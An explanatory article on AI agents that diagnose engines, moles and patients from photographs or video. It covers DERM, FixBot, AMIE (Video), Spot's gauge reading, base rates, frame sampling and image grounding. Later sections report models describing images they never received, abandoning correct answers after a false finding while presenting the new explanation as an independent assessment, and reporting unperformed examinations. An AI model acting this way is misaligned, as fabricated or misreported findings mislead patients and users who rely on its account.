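# AI agents that diagnose machines and people through a camera: reliability, error detection and responsibility

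## What camera-using diagnostic agents are and where they are used

Camera-using diagnostic agents are AI systems that take in photographs or live video of a machine or a person and return an opinion on what is wrong. Most run on a multimodal model, which accepts images, video or sound as well as text. An agent is a model that works towards a goal over several steps. It may request a second photograph from another angle, look up a part number, or talk someone through a test before it answers. Drivers, home repairers, factories and hospitals use these systems but differ considerably in how much of the diagnosis they leave to the software.

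### An engine that will not start and a mole that has changed

A driver whose car won't start can photograph the engine bay with a phone and ask an assistant for the cause. One such assistant is FixBot, made by iFixit, a company that publishes repair guides. FixBot first identifies the exact model from a photograph of the model number or from a database. It then asks questions to rule out possible causes. For a car that won't start, the obvious questions are whether the dashboard lights come on and whether the starter clicks. FixBot searches a library of about 125,000 guides, along with manuals and forum answers, and suggests a likely fault and the part to order. The driver then buys a battery or starter motor, or calls a garage. If the driver does the repair, FixBot answers questions by voice along the way.

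A photograph can show a corroded battery terminal, but not that a clean-looking battery has lost its charge. A flat battery and a failed starter motor may also produce the same symptom, a car that makes no sound when the driver tries to start it. A voltmeter reading would help to tell the two apart. Such a reading is a confirmatory test, meaning a measurement or inspection that can show a proposed diagnosis to be wrong before anyone acts on it, but the driver is free to skip it. ConsumerAffairs, in *I used ChatGPT to help diagnose my truck repair*, lists other things a chatbot cannot determine even when the user uploads pictures, including brake pad thickness and hidden damage.

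The patient with a changing mole follows a more regulated route. In England, a GP who suspects skin cancer makes an urgent referral, and some hospitals then assess the lesion with DERM, a system made by the London company Skin Analytics. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments and devices for the National Health Service (NHS), describes the steps in *The technologies*. Staff photograph the mole using a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens, a magnifying attachment for examining skin, and upload the images. DERM classifies the lesion as one of a short list of types. If it labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway and, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, is advised to keep watching the mole and seek help if it keeps changing. If it labels the lesion cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist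 reviews the case and decides what to do.

A trained photographer takes the picture of a mole through a standard lens, and a specialist reviews worrying results, whereas an engine is diagnosed from whatever picture the driver took. Medicine also has far more controlled evidence than machine repair. The gap in equipment may narrow. Skin Analytics (2026) announced in June that a version called DERM Zero can assess a lesion from an ordinary smartphone photograph, without the special lens, in places such as pharmacies.

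### Four degrees of action

The possible effects of a wrong diagnosis depend on how much is done with the system's output before a person intervenes. Current uses fall into four levels on this measure.

The mildest degree is naming a likely cause, which leaves the user to decide whether to believe the answer and what to do about it. ChatGPT is the most familiar example: the user uploads a photograph, describes the problem and gets back a list of possibilities. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes the company's health feature as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", although users can upload photos to it. People with broken cars use the chatbot in the same way. The news agency AAP spoke to Claire Cunningham, a Brisbane driver who turned to ChatGPT after mechanics had failed in four visits to diagnose a problem with her 2021 Kia Sportage.

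At the next degree, the agent guides a person's physical actions. FixBot does this once the repair begins. In medicine, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed with patient actors that AMIE, a Google research system, can lead a patient through physical examinations over a video call. Guidance carries a risk that a list of causes does not, because the person is now changing the machine or producing the evidence. A wrong instruction can break a connector or make a healthy arm look weak.

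A system may also direct a robot's inspection, so that no person holds the camera. Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, walks through factories and photographs equipment, and the company's AIVI-Learning software interprets the pictures. Since 8 April 2026 that software has run on Google's Gemini models, including Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a version for robots. The customer writes a prompt for each inspection, and the software can then read a gauge, estimate the liquid level in a vessel from its sight glass (a small window), or report conveyor damage and puddles. Google DeepMind (2026) says its work on instrument reading grew out of the need to constantly monitor the many thermometers and pressure gauges at industrial sites. Spot's use is no longer experimental, and International Business Times' *Robot Dog Spot Logs 90,000 Inspections as Boston Dynamics Expands GlobalFoundries Deal*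 (2026) describes its expansion across the factories of a large chipmaker.

In autonomous use, the most advanced stage, the system's result takes effect without a person reviewing the case. DERM can work this way. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that it will go live in all 18 NHS trusts of South East England, a region of 9 million people, from autumn 2026. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) describes a study in which Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and colleagues put 8,391 patients through an autonomous skin cancer pathway at two hospital sites. The AI marked 37% of cases at one site and 32% at the other for discharge, and after exclusions 31% and 25% were discharged on the AI's result.

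These degrees depend on how the software is used. DERM goes from image to label in a single step, so it is barely an agent in the strict sense, but it sits at the top of the scale when a hospital lets it discharge patients without a clinician's check. A hospital can also have a clinician check every case DERM would discharge. NHS England advises hospitals to consider starting that way and to move to autonomous use once they have confidence in how they run it.

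### General models and narrow systems

Gemini and the models behind ChatGPT are general, so the same model can produce an answer about a picture of a rash, a fuse box or a pressure gauge. Nagda and colleagues built AMIE on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. AMIE watches patients perform movements such as raising an arm, and a closely related model reads dials in factories. Narrow systems handle one kind of image. DERM, for example, takes dermoscopic pictures of skin lesions and classifies each lesion as melanoma, one of two other skin cancers, one of three pre-cancerous or atypical categories, or benign. When a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM gives it the more serious label.

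DERM covers only a short list of conditions, which is both a weakness and a protection. NICE's *Committee discussion* records clinical experts' concern that DERM does not identify benign conditions outside its list, which a dermatologist would normally recognise in the same appointment. But a narrow system can have rules that exclude unsuitable cases, whereas a general chatbot will usually accept the photograph and answer. About a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway are not eligible for DERM, for reasons such as hair over the lesion or a position on the palm, the sole or a nail, and a person assesses those patients instead.

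A measured accuracy may no longer apply after the software is updated. DERM's algorithm does not update itself, so a test result continues to describe the product until the company releases a new version. Boston Dynamics updates its inspection models continuously in the cloud and presents this as a benefit, since customers get better readings with no work on their side. It probably is a benefit, but a factory that checked the system's gauge readings in May cannot assume that it is running the same models in November.

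iFixit's FixBot falls between the two types. It combines general models for language, voice and vision with iFixit's own search engine over repair documents, so its answers draw on a manual for the device as well as the models' training. iFixit acknowledges that FixBot still makes mistakes and is less helpful for devices those documents don't cover.

### What counts as a correct diagnosis

Evaluators score these systems against a reference diagnosis, the answer they treat as correct. For a mole, the best reference is a biopsy. But doctors do not biopsy every harmless-looking mole, so studies often rely on something weaker for the rest. In one of the DERM studies that NICE considered, a single dermatologist supplied the reference for every lesion without a biopsy, so the committee had concerns about bias. Nagda and colleagues used actors, and the script set the correct diagnosis in advance.

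The natural reference for an engine diagnosis is the repair that cures the fault, but even this can mislead. For example, a new battery will start a car for a few days even though its alternator has failed. Some tests of chatbots on car trouble have no reference diagnosis. FixMyCar, a company that sells repair services, gave ChatGPT three typed descriptions of symptoms, such as a knocking sound while driving, and asked a London mechanic, Inderjit Matharu, to judge the replies. He found them "broadly accurate", according to Garage Talk's *Can we trust AI with car repair diagnosis and advice?*. The questions were not about a particular car, so his verdict can only mean that the suggested causes were plausible, not that they were right.

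Two numbers describe how well a system's diagnoses match the reference. Sensitivity is the share of real faults or diseases that the system detects. Specificity is the share of sound machines or healthy people that it correctly clears. Either number alone can mislead, because software that raised an alarm over every mole would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Developers can usually trade one for the other by changing the threshold for an alarm.

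### Base rates

Neither number tells a user how far to trust a particular alarm. For that one also needs the base rate, the share of cases that have the fault in the first place. Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and it inspects 10,000 machines of which 1%, or 100, are faulty. It detects 90 of the faults. It also raises a false alarm on 10% of the 9,900 sound machines, which makes 990. Of its 1,080 alarms, then, 90 are correct, or about 8%. In general:

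share of alarms that are correct = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With the numbers above, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or 0.083. If one machine in ten were faulty, half of the same system's alarms would be correct, and if half of the machines were faulty, 90% would be. At the 1% base rate, only 10 of the 8,920 machines that the system passes have a fault, about one in 900.

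A patrolling robot is probably close to the 1% case, since most gauges in a working factory show normal readings. At these invented rates, 90,000 inspections would produce 8,910 false alarms. This figure is not a measurement of Spot, but it shows why a factory should ask for specificity as well as the number of faults found.

The driver's car, by contrast, certainly has a fault, and the question is which one. Each possible cause has its own base rate. Flat batteries are common, so an assistant that blamed the battery every time would be right fairly often without using the photograph.

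According to NICE, 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer turn out to be cancer. DERM had a sensitivity of 97% for cancer in the company's NHS data from April 2020 to November 2023, and the company's economic model assumed a specificity of 42%, based on real-world performance. At these rates, 60 people in 1,000 referrals would have cancer. DERM would flag 58 of them, along with about 545 people without cancer, so roughly one flagged patient in ten would have cancer. With a specificity of 73%, as in some of the other studies NICE considered, it would be nearly one in five. The calculation is rough because the 6% counts referrals and the sensitivity counts lesions.

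This many false alarms matter less here than they would in a factory, because the people DERM flags go to a dermatologist who might have seen them anyway. The greater danger is that it wrongly clears a patient. In the first version of the calculation, DERM clears about 397 people, two of them wrongly, so 99.5% of its all-clears are correct. Stanciuc gives the same figure for ruling out skin cancer, from the company's own monitoring data. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because sending every referred patient home unexamined would be correct 94% of the time.

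### How many people ask

OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT health and wellness questions. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) put the daily number at more than 40 million. By 23 July the weekly number had passed 300 million, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). These figures cover all health questions, including those about diet, insurance and laboratory results. OpenAI does not report how many people send a photograph and ask what is wrong.

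AI companies have published nothing comparable for cars, and the only surveys come from firms with a commercial interest. FixMyCar found that 16% of more than 2,500 drivers had used AI for information about car problems or repairs in the previous 12 months. The respondents were visitors to its website, so they are not a representative sample of motorists. In a second FixMyCar poll, of over 950 drivers, 20% believed they could fully trust ChatGPT's advice on repairs and maintenance.

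Higher figures come from Australia, where the servicing chain mycar surveyed 2,025 vehicle owners. *AI advice reshapes car servicing decisions in Australia* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 47% used AI tools to help decide how to service their vehicles, and that a third of petrol and diesel drivers trusted AI advice at least as much as a professional technician's. In the United States, the parts retailer AmericanTrucks put the share at 56% among owners who attempt their own repairs, in *How Car Owners Are Using AI To Fix Their Rides*. The three surveys used different questions and sampled different groups, so they do not show a trend. Their published results also do not separate drivers who typed a question from those who pointed a camera at the engine.

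## How live video becomes a list of observations

During a live diagnosis, most current models receive a series of separate still images, although to the person holding the phone it looks like a video call. Software picks these images from the camera's video, shrinks them and converts them into numbers, and the model then describes what they show. Each step discards some detail, which the system can often recover only by asking for another view.

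### Lighting and framing

Information is first lost during filming. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, describe AI co-clinician, an earlier Google system for video consultations. They list camera framing, lighting, background noise and delay as reasons signs vary from one call to the next. For example, how pale a patient looks depends on both the light in the room and the patient's skin tone.

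For AMIE's video version, Nagda and colleagues graded clinical signs by how well an ordinary video call can show them. A patient's manner of speaking is easy to observe with little preparation, and so is where they point to show pain. A rash needs good light and a close view, and even then its texture and depth may be unclear. Listening to the heart, pressing deeply on the abdomen and examining the back of the eye require an examiner or special equipment. When such an examination is needed, the correct response is to say that the call is not enough and recommend an in-person visit.

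Machine faults also vary in how visible they are. A photograph from above can show a cracked drive belt but not an oil leak underneath the engine. The angle matters too, because a sight glass seen from below seems to hold a different amount of liquid. OpenAI warns developers that its models may misread rotated images and struggle with panoramic and fisheye ones, so a very wide lens is a poor choice for a cramped engine bay.

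### One frame per second

According to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, an app sends live video to Gemini 3.8 Live as individual images, at most one per second. A phone camera typically records 30 frames per second, so at least 29 of every 30 never reach the model.

OpenAI's *GPT Realtime 2* lists images as a supported input and video as unsupported. webrtcHacks, a site about real-time video technology, examined the original gpt-realtime model and found that it received a snapshot whenever the user asked it to look at something. It received no images of what happened between requests.

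A trembling hand shows what one frame per second can do to a diagnosis. Suppose the hand shakes exactly five times per second. Its position at time *t*, in seconds, is:

x(t) = A sin(2π × 5t + φ)

Here A is the size of the shake and φ is the point in the cycle at which the first frame catches it. The later frames arrive at t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Between one frame and the next the hand completes five whole cycles and returns to where it was, so for every whole number *n*:

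x(n) = A sin(10πn + φ) = A sin φ

If a hand shakes five times per second and the system samples one frame per second, the hand is in the same position in every frame and looks still. If it shook 5.1 times per second, it would be a tenth of a cycle further along in each frame, and the hand would appear to sway slowly, with each sway taking ten seconds. Engineers call this aliasing. Avoiding it takes more than two frames per cycle, or more than ten frames per second for a hand that shakes five times per second.

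A real tremor is less regular, so the hand would probably jump a little between frames, and motion blur might be another hint. But nobody could measure the tremor's rate from such frames, and the rate helps doctors tell one kind of tremor from another.

The same problem arises with engines. At 600 revolutions per minute a crankshaft turns ten times per second, so a chalk mark on its pulley could appear motionless while the engine was running. A warning light that blinks once per second could look permanently on or off. But the Live API accepts audio sampled 16,000 times per second, so a knocking noise can reach the model even when the movement that causes it is missing from the pictures.

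Recorded video gives the developer more control. According to Google's *Video understanding*, Gemini also samples recordings once per second by default, which may lose detail in fast action, but the developer can set a different rate. Several Gemini Flash models have an agentic mode, which Tech Dev Notes (2026) lists among the documentation changes of 1 September. In this mode, the model inspects part of a recording, then returns to particular moments at a higher frame rate or resolution. tbreak, a technology news site, reports that Google's suggested uses include finding split-second changes missed at one frame per second and counting repeated movements.

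A ten-second recording of a shaking hand or a misfiring engine may therefore be better evidence than a live call, if the app uses these options. The recording contains the extra frames, whereas a live app that sends one frame per second may never save them.

### Resizing, compression and tokens

The software may also shrink each image. For example, a 3,840 × 2,160 pixel photograph of a pressure gauge might show the needle six pixels from the nearest mark. Anthropic's *Vision*, the image guide for its Claude models, gives the size to which Claude reduces such a picture, and OpenAI publishes the equivalent rules for GPT-6 Astra. The last column of the table is calculated from the reduced sizes.

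| Model and setting | Image size after resizing (pixels) | Gap between needle and mark (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 3,840 × 2,160 | 6.0 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 × 1,449 | 4.0 |
| Older Claude models | 1,456 × 819 | 2.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 288 | 0.8 |

At the low-detail setting, the gap between the needle and the mark is narrower than one pixel, so they blur together in the image. The developer chooses this setting to save time or money, and the person who took the photograph may never know. Moving the camera closer helps with every model because the gauge fills more of the picture.

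Compression does a different kind of damage, because formats such as JPEG save space by simplifying fine detail. Anthropic warns that the resulting flaws can harm Claude's performance, especially after several rounds of compression. A photograph forwarded through two messaging apps before being uploaded may have been compressed several times. Text becomes hard to read, and a hairline crack could easily become hard to see.

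The model then converts the image into tokens, the units it uses to process all its input. Claude divides a picture into squares of 28 by 28 pixels, and OpenAI's recent models use squares of 32 by 32. Google's *Media resolution* instead lists a token budget for each type of input. Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models allow 1,120 tokens for a still image by default but only 70 for a frame of video. If the tokens divided a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels evenly, each would cover a square about 172 pixels across, compared with 43 for a still image of the same size.

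Google considers 70 tokens per video frame enough to recognise most actions and recommends 280 for small details or dense text. Even 280 is a quarter of the number allotted to a photograph. Gemini may therefore be able to read a part number in a photograph but not in a video of the same part, so a well-designed assistant would ask for a photograph.

The conversion also leaves out a picture's metadata, such as the date it was taken, so neither Claude nor OpenAI's models receive it. If a patient uploads last year's photograph of a mole, the model has no information about the photograph's age unless the patient mentions it.

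### The three agents of AMIE (Video)

Once the model receives the images, it has to describe what they show in words. A simple chatbot does this while composing its reply. AMIE (Video), the version of Google's research system published in August 2026, uses a separate agent for this. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026) explain in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* that careful reasoning takes time, but long pauses in a conversation erode the patient's trust. No single agent could yet both reason well and reply quickly, so they and their colleagues divided the work among three agents that run in parallel.

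The Talker holds the conversation. It replies quickly because it uses little computing power and processes only the last 5 seconds of video. It also has the full dialogue and the latest notes from the other two agents.

The Perception agent reviews a longer stretch of video and sound than the Talker does and keeps a running log of every cue that might matter to the diagnosis. If a patient coughs at the start of the call, the cough soon drops out of the Talker's 5-second window but stays in the log.

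The Planner does the slower reasoning. It keeps a summary of the symptoms, a list of possible diagnoses, a treatment plan and tasks for the Talker, such as asking when a pain began or having the patient move a shoulder. New input from the patient triggers an update, at most once every 10 seconds.

The earlier design, AI co-clinician, had a Talker and a Planner that worked in sequence, and no Perception agent. In simulated consultations run by Nagda and colleagues, the average wait for a reply was 21.4 seconds with the earlier design and 2.6 seconds with the new one. To make the comparison fairer, they had upgraded the earlier design to a newer Gemini model. They attribute the improvement to running the agents in parallel.

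This speed means the Talker may speak from notes that are several seconds old. A patient who suddenly mentions chest pain could get a reply based on the previous plan. Nagda and colleagues limited this risk by having the Planner set broad goals that change only occasionally and by instructing the Talker on how to handle a mismatch.

A written log also preserves mistakes. In one of AI co-clinician's test cases, a patient actor with simulated pancreatitis pointed to the area around the navel, but the system took the pain to be higher up, and Shah and colleagues found that this affected its later questions. Such an error is harder to correct once written down, because someone who later reads "upper abdominal pain" in the log has no reason to doubt it. A separate problem is that a log may contain findings nobody observed.

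Consumer apps also have memory limits. On the Live API, a session with sound and video lasts two minutes unless the developer extends it. AMIE's consultations averaged about nine minutes, so a similar consultation on that service would need the extension. For long sessions, Google recommends condensing earlier material into a single summary, which saves space but loses any detail the summary omits.

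### What the component tests found

To measure what each agent contributed, Nagda and colleagues built 500 short tests. Each consisted of a clip and a conversation that stopped at a chosen moment, when the system had to respond. In one, a patient raises a hand and asks what he or she is showing. Team members acted out 217, and the other 283 came from videos of real patients on YouTube and Reddit. A Gemini model then graded each response from 0 to 1 against written instructions.

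The Talker alone scored 42%. Adding only the Perception agent raised the score to 58%, and the full system scored 59%. The Perception agent helped most with signs that a careful look can reveal. Scores rose from 56% to 91% for eyelid lesions, such as a drooping lid or a lump, and from 33% to 88% for a swollen abdomen and similar signs.

The Planner barely changed the overall score in these tests, but each test ended after one reply, which left little to plan. It did help with some tasks that required reasoning about movement, such as unsteady walking, where the score rose from 32% to 54%. Its benefit was clearer over 20 complete simulated consultations, in which the full system scored 87% and the Talker alone scored 71%. Those simulations supplied visual signs as written captions, for example that the patient was wincing, so the result is evidence of better planning but doesn't test vision.

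AMIE (Video) still did very poorly on some signs, scoring 24% on tremor and 3% on nystagmus, an involuntary flicking of the eyes that can point to a disorder of the inner ear or brain. The sampling example suggests a low frame rate as a likely cause, but Nagda and colleagues did not test this. They describe the weak areas as including subtle signs as well as fast ones. The system scored only 29% on a patient's mood and expressiveness, even though a sad expression can last for minutes.

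These percentages reflect the quality of whole responses, not diagnostic accuracy, so the system could notice a sign and still lose marks for failing to act on it. Nagda and colleagues also warn that the automatic grades may not match doctors' judgements precisely, and used the grades mainly to compare versions of the system. Despite these gaps, AMIE (Video) did well against physicians in a separate study with patient actors, perhaps because asking a question can often make up for a missed visual cue.

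### Asking for another view

When a rash is hard to see, AMIE (Video) can ask the patient to move nearer the window, as a doctor would, but it does not do this reliably. It scored 46% on the group of tests that covers lighting, camera angle, sound quality and framing. In some cases it detected poor sound but carried on without asking the patient to fix it.

Timing is another obstacle because AMIE (Video) takes turns with the patient and cannot interrupt when something happens on screen, so a patient who performs a movement wrongly will finish it before hearing any correction. Sometimes AMIE gave no correction at all. One doctor who reviewed the consultations noted that it did not remark on a patient demonstrating the left knee instead of the right. When AI co-clinician tested a patient's eye movements, it mistakenly told the patient to follow its finger, although it has none.

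A well-chosen request can get around the camera's limits. In an example from Palepu and Schaekermann, a simulated Parkinson's patient holds up a page of cramped, tiny handwriting. The disease affects movement, and the handwriting shows that effect in a form that a single frame can capture. Similarly, a driver with a suspect battery can photograph the display of a voltmeter connected to it.

### How a robot reads a gauge

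Many factory instruments turn an invisible quantity, such as pressure, into something a camera can record, but reading them accurately is difficult. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's model for robots does this with a method it calls agentic vision. The model first zooms in on the dial. It then marks points on the image, such as the tip of the needle and the nearest tick marks, and runs a short program to calculate the proportions between them. Finally, it uses its general knowledge to interpret the result, including the unit printed on the dial.

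The arithmetic for a round gauge is simple. If the marks on either side of the needle have values *a* and *b*, and θ stands for an angle on the dial, then:

reading = a + (b − a) × (θ_needle − θ_a) ÷ (θ_b − θ_a)

Suppose the 4-bar mark is at 108 degrees, the 6-bar mark at 162 degrees and the needle at 121.5 degrees. The needle is a quarter of the way between the marks, so the reading is 4.5 bar. If the model placed the needle's tip 3 degrees too far round, it would report about 4.6 bar. Some dials have several needles that stand for different decimal places. If the model overlooked one of them, or misread the printed 4 as a 1, the error would be much larger, even if the code did the arithmetic correctly.

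In April 2026, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 succeeded on 93% of readings in DeepMind's own instrument-reading test with agentic vision and 86% without it. The extra steps in agentic vision therefore halved the failure rate, from 14% to 7%. The general model Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 67%, and the previous robot model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, 23%. Graesser and Xu do not state how close a reading had to be to count as a success, so factory operators cannot tell whether the failures were small misreadings or dangerous ones.

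Boston Dynamics' Spot robot uses this method on its inspections, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 gives robots a sharper brain*. Spot avoids several of the losses that affect a live call, because it can take its picture up close and most readings change slowly. Zooming in afterwards enlarges only the detail the camera recorded, so glare across the dial would still require a second photograph from another angle. A single picture can also miss a fault that shows up as movement. If a failing pump makes the needle swing between 3 and 6 bar, a photograph might catch it at 4.5, which looks like a steady, normal pressure.

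## Findings that do not come from the image

A diagnosis may depend little on the photograph, even when the photograph shows the fault clearly. The accompanying question often contains clues, and a multimodal model has learned from text which faults and diseases usually go with them. Grounding is the degree to which a stated finding depends on what is in the image. A correct diagnosis can be poorly grounded, and the user usually cannot tell this from the wording of the answer.

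### How the text gives the answer away

A *New England Journal of Medicine* picture quiz for doctors showed a rash under ultraviolet light. In *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023) gave the quiz to GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images. Without the picture, the model still chose the right answer, a skin infection called erythrasma, giving as its reason that ultraviolet light identifies the disease. With the picture, it chose the same answer and added that the rash glowed coral red. This was true, but textbooks describe erythrasma the same way, so the remark does not show that the model used the photograph.

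On 945 of these quizzes, each with five possible answers, GPT-4V Turbo scored higher from the text alone (48%) than from the picture alone (37%), and highest with both (63%).

A model can take the same shortcut with a car. Suppose a driver uploads a photograph of the engine bay and writes that the steering is heavy and whines on tight turns. Low power-steering fluid is a common cause, and a model could name it without the photograph. If the reply adds that the fluid in the picture is below the minimum line, the driver may mistake a guess for an observation. The guess will often be right, but it will be wrong for a driver whose fluid is full and whose pump has failed, even though the photograph could have shown that the fluid wasn't low.

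### Describing a picture that is missing

The simplest way to find out how much a model relies on text is to leave out the image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mirage* with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images in 20 subjects, from chest X-rays to circuit diagrams. The right reply to every question is that there is no image. The models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave confident answers more than 60% of the time on average.

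Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for an answer that describes an image the model never received. GPT-5 wrote a full report on a chest X-ray that did not exist and reported no abnormalities. Gemini 2.5 Pro described small haemorrhages in a missing photograph of a retina. It also identified a missing circuit diagram as an audio amplifier and named the chip at its centre. When two models were asked about the same missing tissue slide, one said it showed kidney and the other said heart muscle, and both gave supporting detail.

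GPT-5 classified the replies, counting each one as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed some uncertainty. For most models, the mirage rate rose to between 90% and 100% when the instructions included basing statements on the visual evidence, as they commonly do in tests and products. The same models detected the missing image more often in ordinary chat apps than through the developers' interface, but this advantage disappeared when the message stated that it had one attachment. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

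Mirages also tend to involve serious disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing image, including a mole, a heart tracing and a brain scan. "Normal" and no diagnosis at all were among the most frequent single responses, but diseases together outnumbered both. Melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment were among the most common diseases. A patient whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could be told they have melanoma. The opposite error is also possible, as GPT-5's report of a normal chest X-ray shows, and the patient would have less reason to question it.

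Asadi and colleagues hypothesize that training is the cause. During training, a model receives an image, a question and the correct answer. If the question alone is enough to predict the answer, the model does not have to learn from the image. The researchers did not examine the models' internal workings.

### The mirage score

Developers usually demonstrate visual skill with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Asadi and colleagues measured how much of a benchmark result survives without the pictures:

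mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

The benchmark MedXpertQA-MM has 2,000 expert-level medical questions with pictures. GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% of them (877) correctly without the pictures and 65.5% with them. Its mirage score is therefore 43.9 ÷ 65.5, or 67%. Each of the four models tested had an average mirage score between 70% and 80% across six benchmarks, including this one.

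Random guessing can raise a model's mirage score. The questions in MedXpertQA-MM have five options, so a model that guessed at random whenever the picture was missing would get 20% right. If it got 65.5% right with pictures, its mirage score would be 31%, even if it relied on the pictures completely. A model that refused to answer without a picture would have a mirage score of 0%.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that cannot accept images on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, to test how well it could do from text alone. On ReXVQA questions it had not seen, it beat every general multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The model would still be useless in a hospital, because it had learned how the benchmark's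 questions and options tend to go together, and a real patient's X-ray does not come with four options written by the same process.

With the image removed, GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks in this comparison when it was told the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when it was not told. Benchmark designers often use such prompts to filter out questions that can be answered without the image, so they have probably missed some.

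### Whether models ignore the pictures they receive

A high score without pictures does not prove that a model ignores pictures when it has them. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right with pictures and 45 right without them, which gives a mirage score of 75%. On those 45 questions, when it had the pictures, the model may have ignored them, or it may have examined them and found that they agreed with the text. The score is the same either way. Asadi and colleagues accept this and say they do not claim that models never use images.

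Better evidence comes from *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models on medical benchmarks and then altered the questions. On quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 scored 81% with pictures and 68% without. On questions from another journal, *JAMA*, it scored 87% and 83%, so its mirage score there would be 96%. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged that the *JAMA* questions could mostly be solved from the text. A high mirage score can therefore reflect the questions more than the model.

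Gu and colleagues next picked 175 of the *New England Journal* quizzes that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. GPT-5 scored 66% with the pictures and 38% without them, compared with 20% for random choice. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with answers from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without pictures fell to 20%, while its score with pictures rose to 91%. Since GPT-5 now did no better than chance from the text alone, most of its correct answers with pictures must have come from the pictures.

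How much the image helps varies with the subject. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models could answer without an image, then tested the models on the rest with images. The three models scored between 67% and 73% on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of general academic questions. They scored between 15% and 23% on MicroVQA, which uses microscope images, about what random guessing among five options would give. The filtering accounts for part of this drop, since it kept only the questions that no model had answered correctly from the text alone. Even so, a model that reads graphs and diagrams well may get very little information from a slide of human tissue.

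### When the words contradict the picture

Text does the most harm when it is wrong. *Multimodal foundation models exploit text to make medical image predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, June 2026) reports tests of eight models on 1,090 cases. Adding a misleading description of the patient cut the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from 84% to 28%. The earlier version of the study included a milder test, in which a fictional colleague suggested a wrong answer. On 348 quizzes that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the picture alone, this suggestion cut its accuracy from 100% to 27%.

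Doctors also rightly use a patient's history when they look at a picture. A cough and a fever make pneumonia more likely, so a model that ignored them would make worse diagnoses. The error is failing to detect that the description and the picture disagree, for example when a car owner writes that a friend suspects the alternator but uploads a photograph of a snapped drive belt.

A small trial found the same weakness in newer models. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, gave four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images in August 2026. After each model had answered from the image, the researchers added a false finding and asked again. Claude Opus 5 abandoned 10 of the 13 correct answers in the comparison when the text attributed the finding to a radiologist, but only one when the same finding came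 from an image-analysis tool. The two conditions also differed in how the message reached the model, so the word "radiologist" may not explain the whole gap.

The explanations changed along with the answers. Claude Opus 5 first described the patient's diaphragm, the muscle under the lungs, as normally domed. After the false remark, it wrote that the diaphragm had lost its dome shape and that this agreed with the radiologist. Someone who read only the second explanation would think the model had assessed the image independently.

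A diagnosis can also change when the evidence stays the same. A brain MRI scan is a stack of slices that a radiologist can scroll through from either end. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) describes a test of whether models could tell glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, from a tumour that has spread there from elsewhere. The table gives the share of patients whose diagnosis changed, for two common types of scan.

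| Model and scan type | Slices in reverse order | Labels swapped in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, T1 with contrast dye | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, T2 | 21.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4, T1 with contrast dye | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4, T2 | 14.4% | 11.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its diagnosis for about one patient in five when given T2 scans in reverse order. These figures measure instability rather than error, because a changed diagnosis may be the correct one. Some changes may also be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question. But neither the order of the slices nor the labelling gives a doctor any information about the tumour.

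### Contextual completion

In a live consultation, a model may report a finding that has no source in the images, even when the camera is working and the model has plenty of images. Shah and colleagues reviewed 20 recorded consultations by AI co-clinician and found that it sometimes reported the results of examinations that had not taken place. They call this contextual completion, which means reporting an unobserved examination finding because the case suggests it.

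Some reported findings were sounds that a doctor would hear through a stethoscope, though nobody had listened to the patient's chest. In the pancreatitis case, the agent inferred rebound tenderness, pain that gets worse when a hand pressing on the abdomen lets go, without asking the questions that would have established it. The finding is easy to believe because it fits an inflamed abdomen. It may also change the patient's care, because rebound tenderness can be a reason to send someone to hospital urgently.

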